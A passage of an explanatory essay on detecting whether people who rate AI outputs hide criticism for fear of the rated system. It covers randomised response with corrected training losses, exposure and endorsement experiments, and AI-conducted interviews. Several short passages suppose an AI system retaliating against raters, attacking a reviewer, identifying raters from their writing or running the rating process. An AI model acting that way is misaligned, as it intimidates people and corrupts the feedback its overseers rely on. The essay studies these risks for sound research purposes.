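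In the crosswise version, a rater considers a sensitive question, "Do you rate this assistant higher than you think it deserves?", and an unrelated one, "Was your mother born in January, February or March?", and says only whether the two answers are the same or different. Suppose a quarter of mothers were born in those months and 1,000 raters respond. About 750 would say "same" if nobody exaggerated, and about 250 if everybody did. A count of 600 again implies that 30% exaggerate.

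In the forced-response version, a cautious person can easily avoid admitting anything by answering "no", which is always a denial. The crosswise version has no answer that is a plain denial, although raters who exaggerate would say "different" more often than others (75% of the time, compared with 25%).

### Reversing a preference label

To protect a comparison, a rater could toss two coins in private before recording a choice. If both land heads, the rater records the opposite of their preference. Otherwise, they record their preference. The probability of a reversal, p, is 0.25.

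Take the earlier example of an assistant's answers about its own faults, where output A plays the faults down and output B is frank. Let π be the share of raters who privately prefer B, and q the share of recorded labels for B. Labels for B come from raters who prefer B and keep their choice, and from raters who prefer A and reverse it:

q = π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p

Solving for π gives:

π = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

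If 80% of raters prefer B, the developer should see B chosen 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time. The formula then gives (0.65 − 0.25)/0.5, which is 80%.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 1 − 2p doubles any sampling error in q when p is 0.25, and q varies slightly more than an unprotected share because it is closer to one half. With 1,000 labels, the standard error rises from 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The table shows the loss of precision for other values of p. Its second column shows how confident an observer could be of a rater's preference after seeing one label, if they began with no idea which output the rater preferred.

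| Probability of reversal | Observer's confidence | Recorded share for B | Standard error, 1,000 labels | Labels needed to restore precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 1.3 points | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 74% | 1.7 points | 1,900 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 65% | 3.0 points | 5,700 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 56% | 7.8 points | 38,500 |

Reversing a quarter of labels still gives a more precise estimate than a list experiment. With 2,000 people and an even split, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, compared with about 4.1 for a typical list experiment.

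Raters would need a new coin toss for every comparison. A fixed fact such as their mother's birthday could not replace the toss, because each rater would then reverse either all of their labels or none, and a few easy comparisons would show which. Even with new tosses, a rater's labels reveal more about them as they accumulate. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomised response loses much of its usefulness when it must protect people who each give many labels.

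### Correcting the training loss

A reward model trained on the reversed labels without correction would still rank B above A, but by too little. The learned gap would be ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 instead of 1.39. The gap shrinks most for strong preferences. Even if every rater preferred B, only 75% of labels would favour it, and the gap could not exceed ln 3, or 1.10.

The developer can undo this by changing the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. For a Bradley–Terry model, the loss on a label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The corrected version also uses the loss the model would have had on the opposite label:

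corrected loss = [(1 − p) × loss(label) − p × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2p)

To see why this works, write L(A) and L(B) for the ordinary losses on the two possible labels, and take a rater who prefers B. They record B with probability 1 − p and A with probability p. Before the division by 1 − 2p, the expected value is therefore:

(1 − p) × [(1 − p)L(B) − pL(A)] + p × [(1 − p)L(A) − pL(B)]

The terms in L(A) cancel, which leaves [(1 − p)² − p²] × L(B). This equals (1 − 2p) × L(B), so dividing by 1 − 2p gives L(B), the loss on the truthful label. The same argument works for a rater who prefers A.

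Suppose the model gives B a probability of 80%, so that L(B) = 0.22 and L(A) = 1.61. With p = 0.25, the corrected loss is −0.47 when the recorded answer is B and 2.30 when it is A. If the rater prefers B, the loss is −0.47 three-quarters of the time and 2.30 a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.22, which equals L(B).

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived this loss for direct preference optimisation and showed that it also applies to reward models. They tested it on a system that completes film reviews and earns a high score for positive ones. They reversed 40% of 10,000 preference pairs at random, trained a reward model on the pairs, and then used it to train the system. The completed reviews scored 0.78 on average with the ordinary loss, 0.94 with the corrected loss, and 0.99 with clean labels. With direct preference optimisation, they scored 0.88 with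 the ordinary loss and 0.99 with the corrected one.

In their theory, randomised response multiplies the amount of data needed by about 1/(1 − 2p)². That factor is 4 for p = 0.25 and 25 for p = 0.4, the same as for estimating an evenly split preference. The factor is larger for lopsided preferences, as the table shows.

The correction is exact only on average, which can cause problems when each pair has a single label, as in many datasets. The corrected loss can be negative, as with the −0.47 in the example, and it has no lower limit. A large network that memorised individual labels could therefore keep reducing the loss by widening the score gaps without learning anything about quality.

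A developer can avoid this by keeping the same loss and changing what the model predicts. If the model estimates that a share P of raters prefer B, it should predict that a share (1 − p)P + p(1 − P) of the records favour B. Training then fits this predicted share to the recorded labels. At P = 80%, the predicted share is 65%, which matches what the developer sees.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, could only prove that this simpler approach worked when reversals were fairly rare, and designed a corrected loss for the other cases. Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, later proved that the simpler approach is close to the best possible for any p below one half, so the corrected loss is unnecessary in theory.

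### What does the protection cost in quality?

Most of this work aims for label differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a rater's label can affect what an observer sees. In the version that suits randomised response, changing a rater's true label must not make any possible record more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If each label is reversed with probability p, then ε = ln((1 − p)/p), so p = 0.25 gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Reversing about 27% of labels gives an ε of 1, and reversing about 38% gives an ε of 0.5.

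The developer can add the randomness after collecting the true labels, or raters can add it before handing them over. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan call these the central and local models. They show that the extra error from privacy shrinks in proportion to the number of labels in the central model, but only in proportion to its square root in the local one, where a hundred times as many labels would reduce the error only tenfold. But central privacy protects raters only from people who later see the trained model. It offers little to a rater who fears the developer, because the developer still receives the true label.

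*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Its method, PrivDPO, starts from true labels and randomly rescales each training update, which sometimes pushes the model in the wrong direction. The next table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Accuracy is again agreement with the human raters on test pairs, so guessing would score 50%.

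| Training | Accuracy, ε = 1 | Reward margin, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Reward margin, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 64.8% | 0.39 | 64.8% | 0.39 |
| Random reversals, no correction | 60.3% | 0.11 | 58.6% | 0.04 |
| PrivDPO | 63.6% | 0.32 | 59.4% | 0.15 |

At ε = 1, training with PrivDPO lost about 1 point of accuracy, while training without correcting for the reversals lost 4.5. GPT-4.1 also compared answers from models trained with PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 to answers from models trained without privacy. The private models won 40–49% of the comparisons, depending on the model family, where 50% would mean equal quality. Most of these results come from one training run per setting.

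PrivDPO is closely connected to reversing labels, although Jiang and colleagues present it as an alternative. Substituting p = 1/(1 + e^ε) into the corrected loss of *Provably Robust DPO* gives the same two possible updates as PrivDPO, with the same probabilities. Raters could therefore toss the coins themselves and the developer would lose nothing further, as long as they followed the instructions. The PrivDPO results are thus a reasonable estimate of what the developer would lose by using randomised response with raters who do so.

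Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, applied randomised response to questions with several possible answers. They trained a model to match the opinions of people in different countries and scored how similar its answers were to theirs, with 1 being a perfect match. The score was 0.69 before training and 0.84 after training without privacy. With randomised labels it was 0.75 at ε = 1 and 0.84 at ε = 5.

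The result at ε = 5 is less impressive than it looks, because randomised response at that setting changes only 2% of labels on a question with four options. An observer could therefore be almost certain of the original label. At ε = 1 it changes 52% of labels, and the model still learned more than a third of what it could have learned from clean labels.

### Honest raters and known noise

These methods start from a truthful label and add noise to it at a known rate. With frightened raters, the label is already false before any noise is added. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan do allow for mistakes already in the data, and suggest estimating the rate of these mistakes by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. But they assume that mistakes are equally likely in both directions.

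That assumption matters because a correction for random reversals only moves the result further from an even split. It can turn 60% for B into 70%, but it can't turn 48% into a majority. If 40% of raters always choose A out of fear and 80% of the rest choose B, the developer sees 48% for B. If the developer then corrects for a supposed error rate of 25%, the figure falls to 46%, further from the 80% who prefer B. Wu similarly argues that when preferences depend on how a question is presented, they produce patterned errors that corrections for independent noise cannot remove.

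Randomised response can therefore help only if the noise makes frightened raters feel safe enough to answer honestly.

### Do people trust the method?

*Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of the method in the half-century after Warner's article. Some results were promising. Zhou (2019) reports that fewer than 10% of Nigerian civilians admitted to collaborating with militants when asked directly, compared with 26% when asked indirectly. Their situation was close to that of a frightened rater, because they had reason to fear armed groups and the state. A meta-analysis cited by Bursztyn and colleagues found that randomised response raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by an average of 11 percentage points.

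The list experiments on voting showed that a higher estimate is not always a better one. In one study of a 2011 referendum in Mississippi, researchers could compare their estimates with the official result, though they could not check how any individual had voted. Direct questions understated the "no" vote by more than 20 points, and randomised response gave higher estimates than either direct questions or lists.

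Bursztyn and colleagues collected 17 estimates from studies in which researchers knew the truth about each person, on subjects such as cheating, arrests, bankruptcy and benefit fraud. The ratio of the estimated to the true rate varied widely, and they conclude that the method performs poorly in many settings. Some designs can produce negative estimates. In the forced-response version, this happens when people who are randomly instructed to say "yes" refuse because they don't want to confess to something they never did.

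Distrust is one explanation. In experiments by Coutts and Jann, fewer than 23% of people in any randomised-response group trusted the method to keep them completely anonymous. More than 79% said they had fully understood the instructions, so a clearer explanation would not have reassured most of them. Their doubts were partly justified, because the method obscures what a person's answer means without making the person anonymous.

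The procedure can also cause alarm. John and colleagues (2018) found that it made questions seem more sensitive, which may lead people to protect themselves more. A rater who had never worried about criticising an assistant might start to wonder why the platform wants them to toss coins first. Requiring coin tosses only for outputs about the system would make this worse by marking those outputs as dangerous. If raters tossed coins for every output, the purpose would be hidden, but the procedure would add noise to labels that need no protection.

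The crosswise version was meant to be less threatening, but Höglinger and Diekmann showed that it can produce false positives, in which people without a trait are counted as having it. Random answering alone can cause this, as it can in a list experiment.

Practice rounds can reduce confusion, and Bursztyn and colleagues recommend them along with reassurance about anonymity. The reassurance has to be brief, since dwelling on anonymity may suggest that there is something to fear. None of these studies involved people rating AI systems. Such raters might find the procedure less strange after repeating it hundreds of times, or they might stop using the coins.

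### When frightened raters ignore the coins

Suppose a share f of raters always record A, the answer that flatters the system, whatever they prefer and however the coins land. The others follow the instructions. The recorded share for B falls to (1 − f) × q, and the developer, who believes that everyone tossed the coins, calculates:

estimated share for B = (1 − f) × π − f × p/(1 − 2p)

The first term is the share that ordinary ratings would show if the same raters were afraid. The second is an extra error, which arises because the developer subtracts reversals that never took place. With π = 0.8 and p = 0.25, the results are:

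| Raters who always record A | Recorded share for B, with coins | Estimate after correction | Ordinary ratings, same raters afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 67% | 72% |
| 25% | 49% | 47.5% | 60% |
| 40% | 39% | 28% | 48% |

The coins make the estimate worse if they don't make raters more candid. A appears to win once 23% of raters ignore the coins and choose A whatever they prefer, while in ordinary ratings it takes 37.5% choosing A that way. A reward model trained with the corrected loss would have the same error, because that loss also assumes that raters follow the coins.

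Randomised response is worth using only if enough of the frightened raters trust it. If a quarter of raters would misreport in ordinary ratings, the estimate for B is 20 points too low. The coins reduce that error only if fewer than about 15% of raters ignore them. With p = 0.1 the limit is about 22%, and with p = 0.4 it is about 7%. Reversing more labels protects each rater better, but it also increases the error caused by raters who don't trust the method.

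Raters who are not afraid can cause a similar error. A rater who sincerely prefers the flattering answer will sometimes be required by the coin tosses to record a criticism they do not believe, and may refuse. If every such rater refused and everyone else followed the instructions, B would receive 60% of labels and the corrected estimate would be 70%, although nobody had hidden a preference.

False labels do more damage when they are introduced after the random reversal than before it. In Weng and colleagues' bounds on the resulting error, the term for false labels is 1/(1 − 2p) times larger when they are introduced afterwards, which is twice as large for p = 0.25. Raters who ignore the coins introduce false labels after the reversal, because they replace the randomised label with one of their own.

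Software could avoid that by reversing a quarter of labels after the rater clicks. A frightened rater could still choose A, but the software would reverse some of those choices too, and the corrected estimate would be no more biased than ordinary ratings. But raters would have to give the software their true preference and trust it to randomise the label before anyone saw it, which requires more trust than flipping a coin themselves.

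With private coins, the developer can at least check whether raters use them. When one answer is plainly correct and the other plainly wrong, almost everyone should prefer the correct one, so the wrong answer should receive about 25% of labels. If it receives only 15%, about 40% of raters are probably ignoring the coins. Pairs on a neutral subject such as arithmetic would reveal laziness or confusion. To detect fear, the developer would need pairs in which the wrong answer flatters the system and the correct one criticises it. If the wrong answer received much more than 25% of labels in those pairs, that would be a warning sign.

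## Can fear be measured by changing what raters believe about the system?

List experiments and randomised response are designed to get honest answers from people who may still be afraid. In an exposure experiment, the platform instead tries to change the reason for raters' fear and checks whether their ratings change too. It shows every rater the same outputs but randomly varies what they believe the system can learn about their ratings.

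The four conditions under which a sensitive question distorts answers are all beliefs, so removing any one of them should remove the distortion. The belief about what the system can learn is the easiest to change, because the platform controls where the ratings go.

Suppose 1,000 raters compare a frank answer about an assistant's faults with a flattering one. The platform tells a random half of them that the assistant can look up their names and ratings, and tells the rest that it can't. Of the 500 who are told it can, 350 (70%) choose the flattering answer, compared with 300 (60%) of the other 500. Random assignment gives both groups the same tastes on average, so the gap of 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6, must come from what the platform told them. Ordinary labels can't show this effect, because a rater can make the same choice out of fear or taste.

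Researchers have run similar experiments on students, citizens and customers. None of those described here measured fear in people who were labelling training data.

### Rating a computer on the computer itself

People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person is the one asking. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people extend the same courtesy to computers. Thirty people completed a task on a computer and then assessed its performance on that computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it higher and more uniform ratings. Another 30 people showed the same pattern with computers that spoke.

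*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text version of the experiment with 132 people. CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines. The computer taught each person 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, and displayed praise for its own teaching, which made the polite response obvious. In the original experiment, ratings averaged 5.6 when people gave them on the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when they used a different one. In the replication, both averages were 5.7.

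The original gap was about 1.6 standard deviations, from groups of about ten people. Studies this small can reliably detect only very large effects, so the effects they find are often exaggerated. Heyselaar's sample was large enough to detect a gap of half a standard deviation, so people have probably become much less polite to desktop computers, if they were ever as polite as the original suggested. But Heyselaar suggests that participants may instead have been polite on both machines, because they assumed that all computers are now connected and that the first would receive their ratings anyway. An exposure experiment on raters could fail in the same way if the protected group doesn't feel protected.

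Results for other devices are mixed. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* tested 25 people with handheld computers and a smartphone, and found that they listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. In Germany, 108 people rated a smartphone that had taught them facts about Canada. They rated it more kindly when they answered on that phone than on their own phones, but not clearly more kindly than when they answered on another borrowed phone.

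*Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022) used an Amazon Echo smart speaker, which is closer to a modern assistant. The speaker asked 100 students 25 questions about university life, then either thanked them, apologised for possibly misunderstanding them, or told them that their answers were inarticulate or made no sense. The students rated the speaker aloud to the speaker itself, then on a separate computer. The table gives their average ratings on a seven-point scale.

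| Speaker's response | Friendliness, told to speaker | Friendliness, on computer | Competence, told to speaker | Competence, on computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.35 | 4.96 | 5.32 | 4.99 |
| Apology | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.88 | 5.16 |
| Blame | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.72 | 4.69 |

Students rated the speaker as friendlier, but not more competent, when they answered it directly. A preference label is usually closer to a judgement of competence, so politeness may affect labels less than it affects star ratings for a likeable product. The rude speaker received lower friendliness ratings than the polite one, even from students speaking to it. The gap between spoken and typed ratings was somewhat larger for the rude speaker, but chance could easily explain the difference.

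The design leaves some doubt about the cause, because every student rated the speaker aloud first and on the computer second. People may give higher numbers in speech, or become stricter the second time. The speaker had no power over the students, so any kindness was probably courtesy rather than fear.

### Reminding people that someone may be watching

People have more reason to fear surveillance by a government. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan online in November 2023. A random third read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity. Another third read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and the rest read only ordinary instructions. Karpa then asked everyone three sensitive questions about whether something was justified, and they could choose "prefer not to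 answer".

| Share who preferred not to answer | Ordinary instructions | Surveillance reminder | Privacy assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesting for political change | 28.6% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Helping Russia avoid sanctions | 31.7% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.6% | 34.8% | 32.3% |

The reminder raised refusals by an average of 3.3 percentage points, mainly because of the question about protests. It had no effect on refusals to answer a harmless question about working more than 50 hours a week, so it had not simply made people less cooperative. The assurance had no detectable effect. The standard error of that estimate was about 0.9 points, which makes a fall in refusals of more than about 1.5 points unlikely.

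One explanation is that few people had been hiding their opinions before the survey, but Karpa considers others that also fit the data. People may react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, or the assurance may have been too similar to the ordinary instructions. People in a country with extensive surveillance also had little reason to believe the assurance. The effect of a reminder and the effect of an assurance are therefore different quantities, and a developer who wants to know how much fear affects ordinary ratings needs to measure the effect of an assurance.

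The reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 points among those who did not. Karpa suggests that well-informed people know better which opinions are risky, but also that the others may already have refused so often that a reminder could add little. Similarly, raters who have read about an AI agent attacking a reviewer might react more strongly when told that a system can see their names.

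People may change their behaviour when observed, even if they have no reason to fear punishment. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people earned money for correct answers and could switch to an AI system's recommendation. Some learned that a member of the research team would review how they used the AI. When the AI disagreed with them, this group followed its advice less often, by 6.9 percentage points from a base of 79%. Their performance also fell. Their pay depended only on their answers, so they were probably protecting their image. A rater who knows that the developer will see their name might likewise choose whatever makes them look discerning.

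An AI system may create less of this pressure than people do. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared people's public and private answers to moral questions after they had seen answers from other participants or from an AI model. People who saw other participants' answers gave significantly different answers in public and in private. People who saw only the model's answers mostly kept their own opinion, and some described the model as a "soulless machine". When the model also gave reasons, people sincerely changed their minds. The AI in this experiment could not punish anyone, so the result is weak evidence about systems that can.

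### Removing the chance to retaliate

Online marketplaces have dealt with a similar problem. When a buyer and a seller can review each other and each review appears immediately, a buyer who complains risks a bad review in return. Hiding both reviews until each side has written one removes this risk, because neither side can react to the other's review.

Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, found signs of such reciprocity in eBay feedback and tested alternative rules, including hidden feedback, in laboratory markets. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*, studied a large randomised experiment on Airbnb. Some hosts and guests could see a review as soon as the other party submitted it, while others had to submit their own first or wait for the review period to end. Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation and lowered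 ratings.

This is good evidence that people rate more candidly when the other side can't respond in kind. But hiding reviews also removes the hope of being praised in return, so the fall in ratings does not measure fear alone. The change also led more people to write reviews, and their experiences may have differed from those of people who would have reviewed anyway. An experiment on people who rate AI systems should therefore count skipped comparisons and compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who dropped out.

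If an AI model grades annotators' work and the annotators also rate the model, a platform could borrow the idea of delay and withhold their ratings until it has settled their grades and next contract. To measure the effect, the platform would randomly assign some annotators to the delay and tell everyone which rule applied to them.

### When a belief changes what raters sincerely prefer

What raters believe about a system can affect which output they think is better, so a change in ratings does not prove that anyone was hiding a preference.

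*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who trusts the car to drive perfectly may sincerely prefer the short road, while someone who expects mistakes may just as sincerely prefer the long one.

To test this, they showed some people a video of the car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which the car drove legally but either faster or more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that if one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage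 points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious.

The evidence is limited. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the final analysis used 46 people per group out of the 259 who took part. It also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. If the videos affected people's confidence as well as their choices, selecting answers this way might have created or enlarged the difference.

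People also change their behaviour when they know that an AI will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes an earlier study by the same team that divided 213 people into two groups. Those who believed they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, although this cost them money.

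Participants may have wanted to teach the AI to be fair, but the researchers did not ask about their motives. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The behaviour also continued after the training ended. *Do people think fast or slow when training AI* describes three further experiments, in which some people learned that the AI would later respond to their own proposals and others learned that it would respond to other people's. Comparing these groups separates concern about one's own future dealings with the AI from a wish to influence it in general.

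These results affect how a platform should word an exposure experiment. If it told only one group that the system would receive their ratings, that group might try to teach the system. If it described the system as impressively good at remembering people, raters might think it more capable and judge its outputs differently. The messages should differ only in whether they say the system can connect a rating to the person who gave it.

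### An exposure experiment for raters

The platform would tell every rater that their ratings will help to train the next version of the assistant. It would then randomly assign each person to one of three groups:

- The ordinary group reads the platform's usual instructions.
- The exposed group also reads: "The assistant can look up your name and your ratings."
- The protected group also reads: "The assistant cannot look up your name or your ratings."

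To make these statements true, the developer would give the assistant access to a file of the exposed group's ratings, with the raters' names, and to no other ratings. The developer would train on the ratings from every group in the same form, without names.

Each rater would then see three kinds of comparison. The most important pairs contain one answer that flatters the assistant and one that criticises it. Neutral pairs, such as two soup recipes, serve as a control, like Karpa's question about working hours. Pairs with a plain factual error show whether a message has made raters more careful. If raters who saw the message choose the flattering answer more often but judge recipes and errors as usual, fear or courtesy explains the change better than effort does.

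The standard formula for the number of raters in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of raters who choose the flattering answer in the two groups being compared. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For a fall from 70% to 60%, n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350.

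| Share in one group | Share in the other | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 90 |
| 70% | 60% | 350 |
| 70% | 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% | 67% | 3,760 |

Detecting a 10-point difference between any two of the three groups would therefore require about 1,050 raters in total. Detecting an effect as small as the one in Kazakhstan would require several thousand per group. A list experiment would be less precise with the same number of raters.

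The formula assumes independent raters who each judge one critical pair. Several labels from one person carry less information than as many labels from different people. If labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.3, 350 labels from 35 raters are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. Repeated labels still help when there are enough raters. With the same correlation and 20 critical pairs each, about 120 raters per group would be enough. Colleagues who compare instructions would discover that the platform had told them different things, so it may be better to assign whole teams to the same group, though this requires more people.

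If the protected group is more candid, the developer can also give the same protection to everyone who rates sensitive outputs and train on their labels directly, without working out which of the old labels were false.

### Changing the name on the output

A platform can also vary whose output the raters think they are judging. Political scientists have used a similar method, the endorsement experiment, to study support for armed groups without asking about it directly. They ask everyone about the same policy but tell some people that a particular group supports it. If support for the policy falls when the group's name appears, people probably dislike the group.

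In *Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments*, Blair, Imai and Lyall (2014) used this method in Afghanistan during the war. They asked men in mainly Pashtun areas about reforms, such as prison reform and the direct election of district councils, and told some of them that the foreign forces led by NATO endorsed the reforms. The endorsement experiment and a list experiment showed similar patterns of support for these forces. A list that included the Taliban worked badly because of floor and ceiling effects. Nobody who heard it gave the lowest or highest possible count, either of which would have revealed their view of the Taliban. Endorsement questions avoid this problem because no single answer reveals what a respondent thinks of the endorser.

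For AI raters, the platform would show the same answer to two groups, telling one group that it came from the system they may fear and the other that it came from a different system. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second prefer the answer, the feared system's name raises the preference rate by 10 percentage points. Detecting a difference that size again takes about 350 independent raters per group.

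The name could raise ratings for reasons other than fear. Raters may admire the system, trust its reputation for accuracy, or enjoy using it. To separate fear from admiration, the platform could vary the name and the exposure together:

| | Assistant can look up ratings | Assistant cannot look up ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Feared system's name | 70% choose the answer | 60% |
| Another system's name | 60% | 60% |

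In this example, the name has an effect only when the feared system can identify the raters, which suggests that they are concerned about its reaction. If admiration were the cause, the name would have about the same effect in both columns. Comparing two differences requires more data than measuring one. For the figures in the table, each of the four groups needs about 730 raters, or about 2,900 in total.

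Showing raters a false name would deceive them, but the platform has honest alternatives. Two systems sometimes give identical short answers, and the platform could truthfully attribute such an answer to either. It could also show the real name to one group and no name to the other. Withholding the name is called blind attribution, and a platform could adopt it permanently if it made ratings more candid. It works poorly when raters recognise a system's style, or when the answer concerns the system's own faults and so reveals which system wrote it.

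Replacing human raters with AI judges would not remove the effect of naming a text's source. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, an article from the University of Zurich, reports that language models judged identical texts differently once they were told who wrote them. The article recommends asking for each judgement twice, with and without the source. The finding shows that this check is useful for both human and AI judges, though the models' bias is not evidence of fear.

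### When the difference understates or overstates fear

Some raters will think the assistant can see everything whatever the platform promises, so a promise of protection won't affect them. After the task, when the question can no longer influence their labels, the platform can ask raters whether they thought the assistant could look up their ratings. Suppose 80% of the exposed group and 40% of the protected group thought so. The messages then changed the beliefs of about 40% of raters, so a 10-point difference in ratings implies an effect of 25 points among them. This calculation assumes that the messages affected ratings only through that belief.

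Disbelief also means the experiment needs more raters. If the belief changes choices by 10 points but the messages change the beliefs of only 40% of raters, the expected difference is 4 points. Detecting it would take about 2,100 raters per group.

Fear that remains in the protected group makes the difference between the groups smaller than the true distortion. Suppose candid raters are evenly split between the flattering and the frank answer, and frightened raters always choose the flattering one. If 40% of the exposed group and 20% of the protected group are afraid, 70% and 60% choose the flattering answer. The experiment shows a difference of 10 points, but fear has added 20 points in the exposed group. Raters may also fear their employer, who still receives every rating. If both groups are equally afraid, the difference is zero.

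The difference between the exposed and protected groups is therefore a lower bound on the distortion in the exposed group, provided that fear always favours the same answer and the messages change nothing else. It may exceed the distortion in ordinary ratings, because the message to the exposed group may create new fear. Suppose 70% of the exposed group choose the flattering answer, compared with 63% of the ordinary group and 60% of the protected group. Then only 3 of the 10 percentage points reflect fear that was already present, and the message to the exposed group caused the other 7.

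A promise of protection can also alarm raters, as coin tosses can. If it makes the protected group more cautious than the ordinary group, it will hide any existing fear or even reverse the difference between the groups. Both messages should be short and neutral, and researchers could run a small trial and ask participants afterwards how worried the instructions made them.

Researchers could make the messages more convincing by lying, and mild deception is common in this field. In the experiments with desktop computers, researchers told participants that the program would choose facts to suit their knowledge, although everyone saw the same 20 facts. Deceiving paid annotators is more serious because they depend on the platform and continue to work for it. If they discovered that one assurance was false, they would have good reason to doubt later ones, even those that were true.

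Telling raters the truth also carries a risk, because the exposed group really would be exposed. That risk may be acceptable with a chatbot that can only answer questions, but it would be hard to justify with an agent that can send emails or publish posts about its raters. For such an agent, the platform could leave out the exposed group and compare protected raters with ordinary ones, which would show whether protection helps without giving anyone a new reason to be afraid.

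## What if the system can see through the protection?

Lists, coin tosses and promises of secrecy protect raters only if the party they fear cannot work out an individual's answer. A pollster in a dictatorship worries that the government will get hold of the survey afterwards, but an AI system might itself conduct the interview, run the rating platform or analyse the results. It may also be able to recognise raters from their writing or past chats.

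### When the system asks the questions

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to discuss AI with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people did so. Claude also sorted their answers into categories and picked out quotations, though Anthropic removed identifying details before its researchers analysed the responses. Anthropic says elsewhere that findings from the tool help shape how it builds Claude.

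About 27% of people worried that AI was unreliable, and 19% said it had not yet delivered what they hoped for, so plenty of users will criticise AI to an AI. But no human interviewer put the same questions to a comparison group, so we can't tell how many people held back. Those who distrusted Claude most may also have declined the invitation, and the questions were about AI in general, not just Claude.

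Other studies suggest that people are fairly comfortable with AI interviewers. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing subjects like crime and personal finances with an AI as with a person. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents who knew the interviewer was an AI still rated its impartiality above the midpoint of the scale. However, neither finding shows whether respondents told the truth.

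Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with a person or an AI. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and obtained about 65% more text. Only students in the AI group skipped questions, perhaps because refusing a machine feels less rude, or because the AI asked so many. The interviews were about getting help with academic work, and the researchers did not measure candour.

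In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 15 students felt less social pressure with a voice bot but gave shallower answers. Their trust depended on what they thought was at stake and on what using a bot suggested about the organiser. Several brought up job interviews unprompted, so they may associate AI interviewers with being assessed.

People adjust their answers to an AI's supposed preferences when it has power over the outcome. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for a job or a college place. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical than people who expected a human assessor, apparently because they thought an AI would value that. In one study, they also described themselves as more analytical than people who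 expected no assessment. The shift was small, at 5.85 for AI assessment against 5.60 for human assessment on a seven-point scale. Participants were also describing themselves, not rating the AI.

An interviewer can also change the opinion it is meant to record. The OSU Democracy Institute's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment on immigration and tariffs with 2,243 US adults. Explaining their reasoning to a chatbot seemed to make people's opinions slightly more polarised. If the rated system interviews its own raters, a developer could have trouble telling whether the interview revealed a hidden preference or created a new one.

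### Recognising raters from what they write

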